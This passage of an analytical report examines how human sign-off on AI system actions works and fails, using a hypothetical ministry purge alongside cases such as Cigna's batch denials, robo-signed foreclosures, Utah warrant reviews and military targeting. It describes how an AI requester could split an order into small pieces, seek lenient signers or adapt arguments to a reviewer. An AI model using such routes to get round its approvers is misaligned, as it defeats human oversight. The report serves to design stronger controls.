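| Signer | What she certifies | What she needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Records officer | The official gave this exact order and currently holds the office | The signed order, and his confirmation through a channel the AI system can't alter |
| Network engineer | What the command will do, to whom and for how long, and how to reverse it | The exact command, the fixed list of names, the results of a test run, and the services that depend on these accounts |
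| Lawyer | A specific law permits these effects on these people, given this evidence | The law, the engineer's report, the evidence, a count by office, the question the AI system was answering, and the alternatives |

The lawyer should work outside the official's chain of command. A rule should also protect her from punishment for refusing or for asking questions, a protection Hering did not have.

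The order could be a purge even if every certificate is accurate. The records officer confirms that the official gave it. The engineer correctly reports that the command blocks logins, email and door passes. The lawyer confirms that the law permits a "temporary restriction of access" during a security incident, but she hasn't read the engineer's report and assumes that people can still appeal online. Nobody has asked whether two failed logins are enough evidence, or what happens to the election if most of the electoral commission can't work. The engineer thinks these are legal questions, and the lawyer thinks the security staff have dealt with them. People put less effort into a check when they share it, and dividing the work also gives each person a plausible reason to ignore the other parts.

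Dividing the review among signers also removes the redundancy that makes a quorum useful. In the earlier calculation, three signers who each checked the whole request and missed 30% of bad ones together let through only 2.7%. If each signer checks only her own part and each bad request has a single fault, only one person can catch it, so 30% of bad requests pass. If one bad request in ten has a fault that falls outside everyone's part, the figure rises to 37%.

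Specialists can still be the better choice when other signers would rarely recognize the fault. Suppose each generalist misses 70% of legal faults, each lawyer misses 20%, and all of them work independently. About 34% of legal faults would get past three generalists, compared with 20% for one lawyer and 4% for two.

To close the gaps between the parts, the engineer should sign first. The lawyer's certificate should then include the digest of the engineer's report, which extends effect binding to the legal judgement. Each certificate should also list what its signer did not check.

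The ordinary signers would read all three certificates and decide whether the evidence justifies cutting off these people's access. The certificates should be required before that vote but shouldn't count as votes. Otherwise, under a 3-of-5 rule, the records officer, the engineer and the lawyer could release the order on their own without any of them having decided that 12,000 people should lose their access.

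## Can one approval cover many actions?

Signers who tire of frequent requests can approve many actions at once. A batch approval covers a complete list of actions. A session approval permits a given kind of action until a task or working day ends. A standing pre-authorization permits any future action that meets stated conditions, possibly for years.

| Form of approval | What the signers would approve in the case of the 12,000 officials | What they can't tell when they sign |
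|---|---|---|
| Batch | 12,000 suspensions, listed by name | Whether each name belongs on the list, unless they check it |
| Session | Any suspension the AI system considers necessary during today's security incident | Which accounts it will suspend, or how many |
| Standing pre-authorization | From now on, the suspension of any account with two failed logins in a year | Who will meet the condition, and what else will be happening then |

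A signer approving a batch mostly judges how somebody drew up the list. For a session, she judges the task and how far to trust the system that will carry it out. For a standing rule, she judges the wording of a condition that software will later apply to each case.

That software can be wrong. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools into categories such as "spend money" and "delete something", so that a user could forbid a whole category. In a simulation, the model failed to block 14% of the tools in forbidden categories and blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was often confident when it was wrong.

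### Sessions and spending mandates

Coding agents already let one approval cover many actions. A programmer who has approved one file edit can typically approve further edits for the rest of the session. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also have standing rules. In Claude Code, these can allow or deny particular commands, file locations and websites, or require the agent to ask first. Session approvals are convenient but weak, as the tests by Kodathala and colleagues showed.

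The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed records called mandates. A shopper who is present signs a mandate for the exact goods and price, which approves one action. A shopper who will be away can sign a mandate with conditions, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent buys when it finds a match. The signature later proves what she authorized. But if she signed for "running shoes under $120", the mandate also covers a $119 pair she dislikes, and it covers more than one pair unless it limits the number of purchases.

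### One bad item among many

Suppose the purge has only five real targets, the members of the electoral commission's board. The other 11,995 accounts on the list belong to people who have left the government, and closing them is sensible. A signer who opens 30 records at random has about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of the five. She would have to open about 4,400 to have a 90% chance.

Even if she finds one, she can only approve or refuse the whole list. Refusing protects five people but leaves 11,995 disused accounts open to intruders, and her colleagues may think she is being obstructive. Large batches nearly always raise this problem. If one item in 1,000 is bad, a list of 12,000 contains 12 bad items on average, so neither approving nor refusing all of it is right. Signers need to be able to strike out individual names, and the trusted display should list current staff in sensitive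 posts separately.

The American health insurer Cigna rejected claims in batches. Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each test or treatment with the diagnoses Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off on denying the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

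Cigna made the decision that mattered earlier, when it chose what to put on the list. In 2014, its officials estimated that adding a test for nerve damage would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added it. In effect, Cigna had a standing rule, and the doctors' signatures made it look like thousands of individual medical judgements.

Cigna disputes this account. It says that its medical directors review the mismatches, that the process uses no artificial intelligence, and that it automatically pays 94% of the claims subject to this check. Patients have already had the treatment by then, and their doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. If this is right, the rule may have done less harm than one would expect from the number of denials. But it is hard to see what a doctor could review in 1.2 seconds. One patient, a physician, appealed the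 denial of a $350 blood test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary.

A class action over the system is unresolved. The judge ruled that three plaintiffs had no standing to claim that the software had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, shows that they were still taking testimony. The trial was set for November 2027.

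### Thousands of separate signatures

Requiring a separate signature for each item doesn't prevent bulk approval. After the US housing crash, mortgage companies needed sworn statements to foreclose on homes, and a few employees signed a great many of them. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000, according to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*. An employee of OneWest Bank testified that she spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document and didn't read all of them.

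Stephan described his routine in the Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010). He compared the sums owed with the company's computer records and looked at the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He didn't read every paragraph or inspect the attached exhibits, and he agreed that he didn't know whether the rest of a statement was true. He estimated that this type of document took him five to ten minutes. Even at five minutes each, 6,000 documents a month would take 500 hours, about three times a normal working month, so he must have handled most of them much faster.

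Each signer assumed that someone else had checked the facts. Stephan relied on outside lawyers, and the OneWest employee relied on a contractor. A Chase employee testified that she had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Even with a quorum of such signers, no one signing a document would have known whether it was true.

The allegations involved companies that serviced $6.4 trillion in mortgages. The banks maintained that they had not foreclosed on anyone wrongfully, but the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which Congress set up during the financial crisis, considered the implications unclear. In the best case, the panel wrote, the facts in the statements were accurate and the companies only had to redo the paperwork. In the worst case, the signatures covered up a lack of proof. Sworn statements are meant to give a court evidence, but a court could not tell from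 these statements which case was true.

### Changes after approval

Suppose that two years ago the signers approved the rule about two failed logins. They tested it on the previous year's records, found that it would have suspended 300 accounts, and thought this reasonable. The ministry then introduced longer passwords, which people often mistype. Now 12,000 officials meet the condition, including 310 at the electoral commission, and an election is three weeks away. Effect binding doesn't help, because the rule hasn't changed since the signers approved it. Two of the signers may also have left the ministry.

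The theft from Drift, a trading service on the Solana cryptocurrency network, shows the danger of approvals that don't expire. On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $285 million using approvals signed in advance, according to BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026). Two signatures from a five-member council were enough to hand over control of the service, with no delay before execution. A signed Solana transaction normally expires after roughly 90 seconds, as Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* notes, but these used a feature that kept them valid indefinitely, so the thieves could collect approvals first and use them later.

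These approvals were harmful from the start, so any mistake the signers made wasn't a failure to foresee change. BlockSec believes that misleading requests induced them to sign. Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that the attackers had compromised at least two contributors' devices and used them to obtain the approvals, so it is unclear how much the signers saw. In either case, a short expiry would have made the attack harder. When the council's membership changed on 27 March, the approvals the attackers had already collected became invalid, and they had to get new ones. Brooks (2026), in *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*, reports that Solana's developers have since proposed removing durable nonces, with deactivation planned for 2027.

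### A purge in small pieces

Splitting a large order into small pieces is even easier under a standing rule, because nobody has to approve each piece. Suppose the ministry lets the AI system suspend up to 200 accounts per request without fresh approval. The system could suspend 12,000 officials with 60 requests. If the limit were 200 per day instead, the purge would take two months, and people may get used to it as it grows.

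The pieces can also be different kinds of action. The system could suspend some officials' logins under a security rule, cancel others' door passes under a building rule, and put a third group on leave under a staffing rule. The count under each rule would stay low, so a total is useful only if it covers everyone who can no longer do their job, whichever rule the system used.

### An experiment with rules written by users

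Yan's experiment compared setting rules in advance with approving each action individually. Seven of the agent's 18 actions during the simulated day, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond its assigned tasks.

One group approved or denied each action. For another group, a language model let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unauthorized ones. The third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The researcher had assigned the actions to categories by hand, so the software could not misclassify them.

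| Design | Unauthorized actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model refers some actions | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Rules written by users | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% compared with individual approval, but they didn't reliably save time in such a short session. They also blocked fewer unauthorized actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than with individual approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points lower than with the model, though the 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Completion of the necessary actions was high in all three groups, and people who wrote rules felt no less in control than the others.

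The rules did poorly mainly because they settled so few decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. "Allow" and "never" rules blocked 31 of the 46 unauthorized actions they settled, while participants blocked only 66 of the 199 they decided at a prompt.

It is less clear why people who had written rules approved more at the prompt than people who hadn't. Selection explains part of the difference, because participants who had chosen "never" for private information didn't see those prompts, and those who did were probably more permissive. But 31 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending, so selection can explain little of the difference there. Of those 31, 19 approved the lounge pass, compared with 11 of 34 in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps people who have written rules feel they have already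 protected themselves, but Yan's data can't test that.

The experiment has weaknesses. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, without random assignment, although the gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random. Nobody risked real money or data, and the four broad categories may have been too crude for anyone to choose "never" with confidence. The "never" rules also blocked 11 necessary actions. For a ministry, the result still suggests that a rule such as "consult the signers in unusual cases" shouldn't count as a safeguard by itself, because it postpones the decision to a time when the signers may be less careful.

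### Why approve anything in advance?

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues for deciding on each action when the agent attempts it, rather than granting broad trust at the start. Software can do this by checking every action against a rule. The best argument for having people judge the rule instead of each action is that they can't review thousands of actions without losing attention.

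Suppose three signers each spend two minutes on each of 1,000 password resets a year. That takes 100 hours, and no request gets much thought. If each signer instead spent five hours on a rule for password resets, it would take 15 hours. They could consult a lawyer, test the rule on old records and argue about the exceptions. A rule also has to be written before anyone knows exactly whom it will affect, so it is harder to aim at particular people, unless the requester drafted it with them in mind.

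Advance approval can also be the only way to act in time. If intruders hijack 40 accounts at three in the morning, the ministry could lose its data before three signers wake up and read a briefing.

President Eisenhower faced a much graver version of this problem, because a Soviet attack might have killed him or cut his communications before he could order a response. In 1957 he approved an advance authorization to use nuclear weapons, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had instructions that let them use the weapons in response to certain kinds of attack if there was no time to get his decision. If Soviet leaders suspected this, they had less reason to hope that destroying Washington would prevent retaliation.

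Under this arrangement, commanders would have had to decide, in confusion and with poor information, whether an attack was serious enough and whether the president was really out of reach. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander who faced a substantial Soviet military action and couldn't contact him might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Eisenhower still had a serious reason to delegate, because requiring his personal approval could have left nobody able to respond. A ministry that wants to suspend 12,000 accounts based on old login records has no comparable reason.

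### Limits that keep the approval meaningful

A signer can't foresee every action a rule will permit, but she can ask what the worst permitted set of actions would be and whether she would accept it. For the rule about two failed logins, the worst case is the loss of most of the civil service. Limits should reduce the worst case to something she can picture and would be willing to defend. In the ministry, such limits might work as follows.

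The rule covers only accounts that show specific signs of a takeover, such as logins from two distant countries within an hour. It blocks logins but not telephones or door passes, and it excludes the electoral commission, the courts and the auditors. Anything outside the rule needs a new approval. Before signing, the signers see real cases that the rule would and wouldn't have covered, similar to the previews Yan recommends for users.

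**Cumulative ceiling.** Across all rules and requesters combined, the system may block no more than 100 accounts at once and, as suggested earlier, no more than 5% of any office. If the electoral commission weren't excluded, the ceiling for its 420 staff would be 21 suspensions, far fewer than 310. For a board of five, 5% is less than one person, so blocking any member would need a new decision.

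Each block ends after 24 hours unless the signers extend it. The rule lapses after 90 days, or sooner if somebody calls an election or the group of signers changes. To renew it, the signers test it again on recent records. If they had retested the rule about failed logins, they would have seen, before the system suspended anyone, that the number of affected accounts had risen from 300 to 12,000.

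At Drift, a signer couldn't revoke an approval alone, because the approval stayed valid until whoever controlled the underlying account cancelled it. In the ministry, any one signer should be able to stop the rule immediately, but restarting it should require the full quorum. A mistaken stop slows the ministry somewhat, since it can still request individual approvals. The software has to check for a revocation just before each action, not only when the rule is first loaded.

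**Later review.** The next morning, the signers receive a list of every account the system blocked, with the evidence for each. They restore any wrongly blocked accounts and decide whether to change the rule. The review shouldn't depend on complaints from the people affected. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a denial under its system, and an official who has lost access to her email may not know whom to ask.

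## How closely do officials review what they sign?

US police usually need a warrant from a judge to search a home. The officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and the judge should approve the warrant only if the affidavit shows probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. In principle, this is a much stronger check than the one Cigna's doctors provided, because the judge is independent of the police, nearly always has a law degree and has clear authority to refuse.

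### Three minutes for a search warrant

Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge opens an affidavit and when she decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications that more than 3,200 officers sent to nearly 120 judges from March 2017 to January 2020. Of the applications that officers did not withdraw, judges approved 93% the first time and 98% eventually.

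The median review took 3 minutes and 3 seconds, and one review in ten took a minute or less. These times include everything between opening the affidavit and deciding, so they overstate how long judges spent reading. Computers don't seem to explain the speed, since a 1985 study by Van Duizend and others observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes and 12 seconds.

Three minutes is long enough to read the facts in a typical approved affidavit. Their median length was 465 words, which would take an average adult about two minutes. The full affidavits had a median length of 979 words, or about four minutes of reading, but much of that is standard wording and the officer's account of his own qualifications.

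Judges spent hardly any more time on long affidavits than on short ones, which is harder to explain. The correlation between length and review time was 0.07. After the researchers controlled for differences between judges, districts and types of warrant, ten extra words added about one second, equivalent to reading at 600 words a minute. They conclude that judges skimmed or didn't finish at least half of the affidavits they approved.

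The Utah Judiciary disputes the study's conclusions, saying that it told the researchers about inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that reviews average about 12 minutes per warrant in its own data (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the study's three minutes is a median and the judiciary's 12 minutes appears to be a mean, which a few very long reviews can raise considerably. The study's own mean was nine minutes, after the researchers removed 17 cases in which the clock had run for more than 60 hours.

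### Careful applicants and missed errors

Judges may approve most warrant applications because most are good. Officers learn what judges require, and they don't want a court to throw out their evidence later. In some districts, prosecutors often check applications first. Probable cause is also a low standard. Review can be effective without many refusals if officers who expect a refusal gather more evidence or don't apply.

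As with any signer, the approval rate alone can't show how much of this is true. de Figueiredo and colleagues had no independent measure of how many applications deserved approval, and the state hadn't kept the text of the refused applications.

Judges took a median of nearly seven minutes to refuse, more than twice as long as they took to approve, even though one missing element is enough to refuse and an approval requires checking them all. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and finish quickly if everything looks normal. Judges also have to give a reason when they refuse, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

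To look for errors, the researchers read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. They found most justified, but several had very thin support. In one case, police who had found a stolen gun under a car seat got permission to take DNA from two suspects, although the affidavit didn't explain why they needed it. In another, evidence against one internet subscriber led to a warrant to search everyone living in the house.

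The researchers then read 40 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, excluding resubmissions and the formulaic warrants for drunk-driving blood tests. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time raid in which police could enter without knocking. The affidavit had nearly 2,700 words of dense factual argument, so the judge would have had to read about 3,500 words a minute to finish it in that time. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve the seizure of "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant didn't name the owner or an address, so it technically applied to any phone that fitted the description. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who had read the warrant would have noticed it.

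More time can't fix every problem, because the judge hears only from the police. In 2020, a Louisville judge signed five warrants in 12 minutes, including the one for the raid in which officers killed Breonna Taylor in her home. Investigators later found that the police had lied in the application. The affidavit also gave little or no evidence that officers needed to enter without knocking, and a slower judge might have asked about that. But she could not have detected a plausible lie just by reading carefully.

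### Waiting for a lenient judge

Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while others approved fewer than 80%. Even within one district, some judges were 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to approve than their colleagues. The strict judges weren't rubber-stamping, but their strictness may not have protected many people. Police officers told the researchers they knew which judges to avoid and often waited for a more favourable judge to come on duty before applying. Officers could also resubmit a refused application, and they submitted one application 17 times.

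The same thing could happen to a quorum. If an AI system or its user can choose which signers to ask, or wait until the lenient ones are on duty, the strict signers' refusals will matter much less. This would further weaken a 3-of-5 rule with private refusals, since the requester can already go from one signer to the next.

### Twenty seconds for a target

Officers who approve military targets may have even less time than these judges, and nobody can reverse their mistakes on appeal. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army was using an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his sources, quoted by Longreads (2024), said that people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" for the system, spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the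 target was male.

Fortune (2024) summarizes the sources as saying that Lavender's list had as many as 37,000 names at one point and that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90% accurate. If one name in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people on a list of that length weren't militants. Checking that a target is male would reveal an error only when the system had picked a woman, so it would not protect a male rescue worker whose data resembled a militant's.

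The army rejected this account. In a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces' response to claims about use of 'Lavender' AI database* (2024), the army described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that analysts must independently verify each target, and that every strike requires its own assessment of the military advantage and the expected harm to civilians.

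The reply mostly describes what the army's directives require, while the sources describe what they say officers did, so both could be partly true. The sources are anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their accounts. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by a British defence research institute, notes that outsiders can't fully check the claims unless the army gives them access to its systems. The most useful record would show how many of the system's suggestions officers rejected, and why.

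Human Rights Watch (2024) investigated the information behind such decisions and concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. If the data are bad, an officer who spends ten minutes on a decision may do no better than one who spends 20 seconds.

### The school in Minab

Outdated data seems to have contributed to a targeting error on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, when a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) states that at least 175 people died, most of them children. Two unnamed US officials told The Intercept that a military investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States carried out the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), citing the New York Times, adds that the strike relied on outdated targeting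 data.

The US military was using AI heavily in this campaign. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System, a program that combines data and supports decisions, helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that human oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded. This doesn't show that AI chose the school, and unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* say the mistake was human.

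The quality of review may not depend much on who proposed the target. Semafor notes that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information, and didn't compare current images with earlier ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. However many reviewers there were, they could all have made the same mistake, as the signers at Bybit did. A second source, even a public map, might have exposed it. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts now want software to compare targets with such maps and refer discrepancies to a person.

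Official findings about the human review have been slow to appear. An official quoted by KEYT, a California television station, said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. An officer from outside Central Command, which ran the campaign, submitted an initial report in April 2026, but members of Congress have complained that the command had held on to it since then, according to Egypt Independent. Until the military releases a full account, it will be hard to tell whether the reviewers were careless or carefully reviewed the wrong information.

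Pressure to review faster is growing. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may select targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early US experiments with military AI in Somalia reduced harm, though supporters hope the technology will make strikes more accurate.

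### Patriot and Aegis

Two American air-defence systems show how much an organization can influence the way people review a machine's suggestions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both detect aircraft and missiles with radar and guide missiles to destroy them. Both can leave the decision to fire to a person, or fire automatically unless a person intervenes.

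| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal practice | Official guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine prefers decisions by people |
| Who identifies a target | Operators who learned to react quickly and trust the system | Several qualified sailors, who can do it by hand even in an automatic mode |
| Training | Critics said it emphasized "rote drills" over judgement | Manuals warn that parts of the system can fail |
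| A fatal error | In 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and nearly 300 people died |

In some of the Patriot incidents of 2003, the system was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the attack on a misidentified target. So these operators had the authority and the technical ability to refuse. Kahn and colleagues quote another researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with inadequately trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

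The Navy's approach didn't prevent disaster either. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had correctly identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew was fighting Iranian ships and had warnings of an attack that weekend. They overrode correct information from the machine, which is the opposite of automation bias. Teaching signers to distrust an AI system therefore isn't enough, because they also need to recognize when it is right.

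The Navy's 1991 training manual tells crews that if an aircraft doesn't answer the electronic request to identify itself and time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A ship under attack may need to act despite uncertainty, but a ministry that is unsure whether to suspend 12,000 officials should hold off.

### What the law requires of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is unusual in naming automation bias. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Organizations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

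The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone. A false match could do some of the most damage in police, migration, border control and asylum work, but EU or national law can waive the rule there if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

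The requirements for high-risk uses of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a government that bought a system solely to identify security risks among its officials might argue that the system is exempt.

"Separately" requires each person to do the check, not just add a signature. But the Act's introductory text suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's log could be enough. A log can show that two officers each clicked "confirm", but not that either of them compared the faces. If both look at the same blurred photograph with the same high match score beside it, they may well make the same mistake.

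European data protection law gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Guidance from the European data protection authorities says that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", so an organization can't avoid the rule just by having an employee press a button. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

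The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in 2023 to the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found the review was little more than a symbolic act. The three signers in the ministry might fail the same test if they saw only a risk score and the number of accounts.

US policy on weapons is looser. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target, and what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before deployment. This is multi-party sign-off on a type of weapon, similar to approving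 a standing rule, rather than on individual attacks. Because the directive covers weapons, it largely excludes software that only suggests targets to people.

### Can a duty to review make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee algorithms. He points to experiments showing that people generally can't do what the policies expect, such as recognizing which of an algorithm's recommendations are wrong. As a result, he argues, the policies legitimize flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

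A review can give legal protection to a mistake. In the United States, for example, a court can usually accept evidence from a search under an invalid warrant if the officers relied on the warrant in good faith. The judge's signature therefore makes the evidence harder to challenge, even if she signed after 39 seconds. Without any review, the police would have to defend the search on its merits.

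Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm in the first place and to present evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review and reject the plan. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Under his proposal, the ministry would test whether signers notice bad suspension orders before relying on them to stop one.

The main reply is that review can change outcomes when reviewers have enough time, information and power. The best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, and a computer model gives each report a risk score. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores without the staff knowing. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to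 follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to override it.

A later study of the same office, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), found that following the model alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated. The gap in the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. The staff therefore had a real effect on who was investigated, though the smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that their decisions were more accurate.

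Data from Utah give weaker evidence for the same reply. Judges with law degrees had about 60% lower odds of approving a warrant than judges without them, and former prosecutors had about 30% lower odds than other judges. Perhaps people who have written warrant applications, or defended them in court, know where to look for problems. But these are correlations, only a few judges had no law degree, and stricter judges aren't always more accurate.

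Green's argument and the reply are compatible because they concern reviewers in different conditions. The staff in Allegheny County could look up a family's records and had information from the person who made the report, so they could notice when a score didn't fit what they already knew. The signers in the ministry would lack that advantage if everything they knew about the 12,000 officials came from the AI system. To be in a similar position, they would need to be able to open the login records themselves and call the electoral commission before deciding.

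## Which procedures make approval informed?

Signers who can open the login records might not do so. An organization can't observe whether a signer has thought about a request, but it can control what she sees first, what she has to write down, how long she has and how many requests she gets. Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step, such as a checklist, that interrupts a quick decision to make someone think.

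### Deciding before the AI recommends

In the best-studied procedure, the signer reviews the facts and enters "approve", "refuse" or "not enough information" before seeing the AI's recommendation. She can change her answer afterwards, but both answers stay on record.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this online with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a substitute for it. A simulated AI misidentified the main ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to either answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion.

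When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, participants who were shown its suggestion right away followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for participants using the three forcing designs. The share of correct answers was 8% without forcing and 27% with it. But people without any AI got 49% right on the same meals, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs didn't differ measurably.

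Across all meals, the forcing designs did no better than immediate advice (57% correct compared with 56%), which implies that participants also rejected some good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out the same drawback, which a quorum can probably tolerate.

A later test, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), was less encouraging. Seventy doctors worked on difficult cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who answered before seeing the AI's opinion scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw it first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. However, the AI alone scored slightly higher than either group, so the trial mostly measured how well doctors use good advice rather than whether they resist bad advice.

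In that trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, and the researchers saw signs that its supposedly independent analysis drew on them. The system that writes a ministry's briefings therefore shouldn't have access to the signer's first answer, or it could adapt its arguments to her.

Judging before reading the briefing also makes it easier for signers to admit ignorance. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%, and from 39% to 7% when participants had money at stake. A signer who has already recorded "not enough information" has to decide whether the briefing supplied the missing information.

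The procedure fails if she enters a careless first answer and then relies on the briefing. It also fails if the only facts available at the start come from the requesting AI, so she needs a trusted card first. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles language models play in decisions, cites work in which forcing functions made automation bias worse.

### Questions about the request

The software can also keep the "approve" button locked until the signer answers a few questions, such as how many of the electoral commission's 420 staff would lose access, or how long restoring it would take.

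Medical researchers have long used such questions to check whether volunteers understand a study before they consent to it. In 2004, Flory and Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve this understanding. Quizzing people and correcting their mistakes raised their scores, but the trials tended to repeat the same questions, so volunteers may have memorized the answers. Longer conversations with staff looked more promising. For a quorum, this suggests that a wrong answer should lead to a call with the engineer or the lawyer, because a signer who can just try again may guess until the button unlocks.

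The evidence from studies of AI is weak. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for several writing tasks. Some first answered multiple-choice questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some neither.

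People who answered the assumption questions accepted faulty drafts least often. The difference was significant compared with the "what if" group, but not compared with the group without questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, assumption questions were associated with less accurate reviews than no questions. These results give little support to the paper's recommendation of assumption questions. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although that group accepted the most faulty drafts, so signers' own opinions may be a poor guide to what works.

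The signers' own office should write the questions, and at least one should cover something the requester had a reason to leave out. A signer who has read only the security briefing could correctly answer any question about hijacked accounts and still not know about the election.

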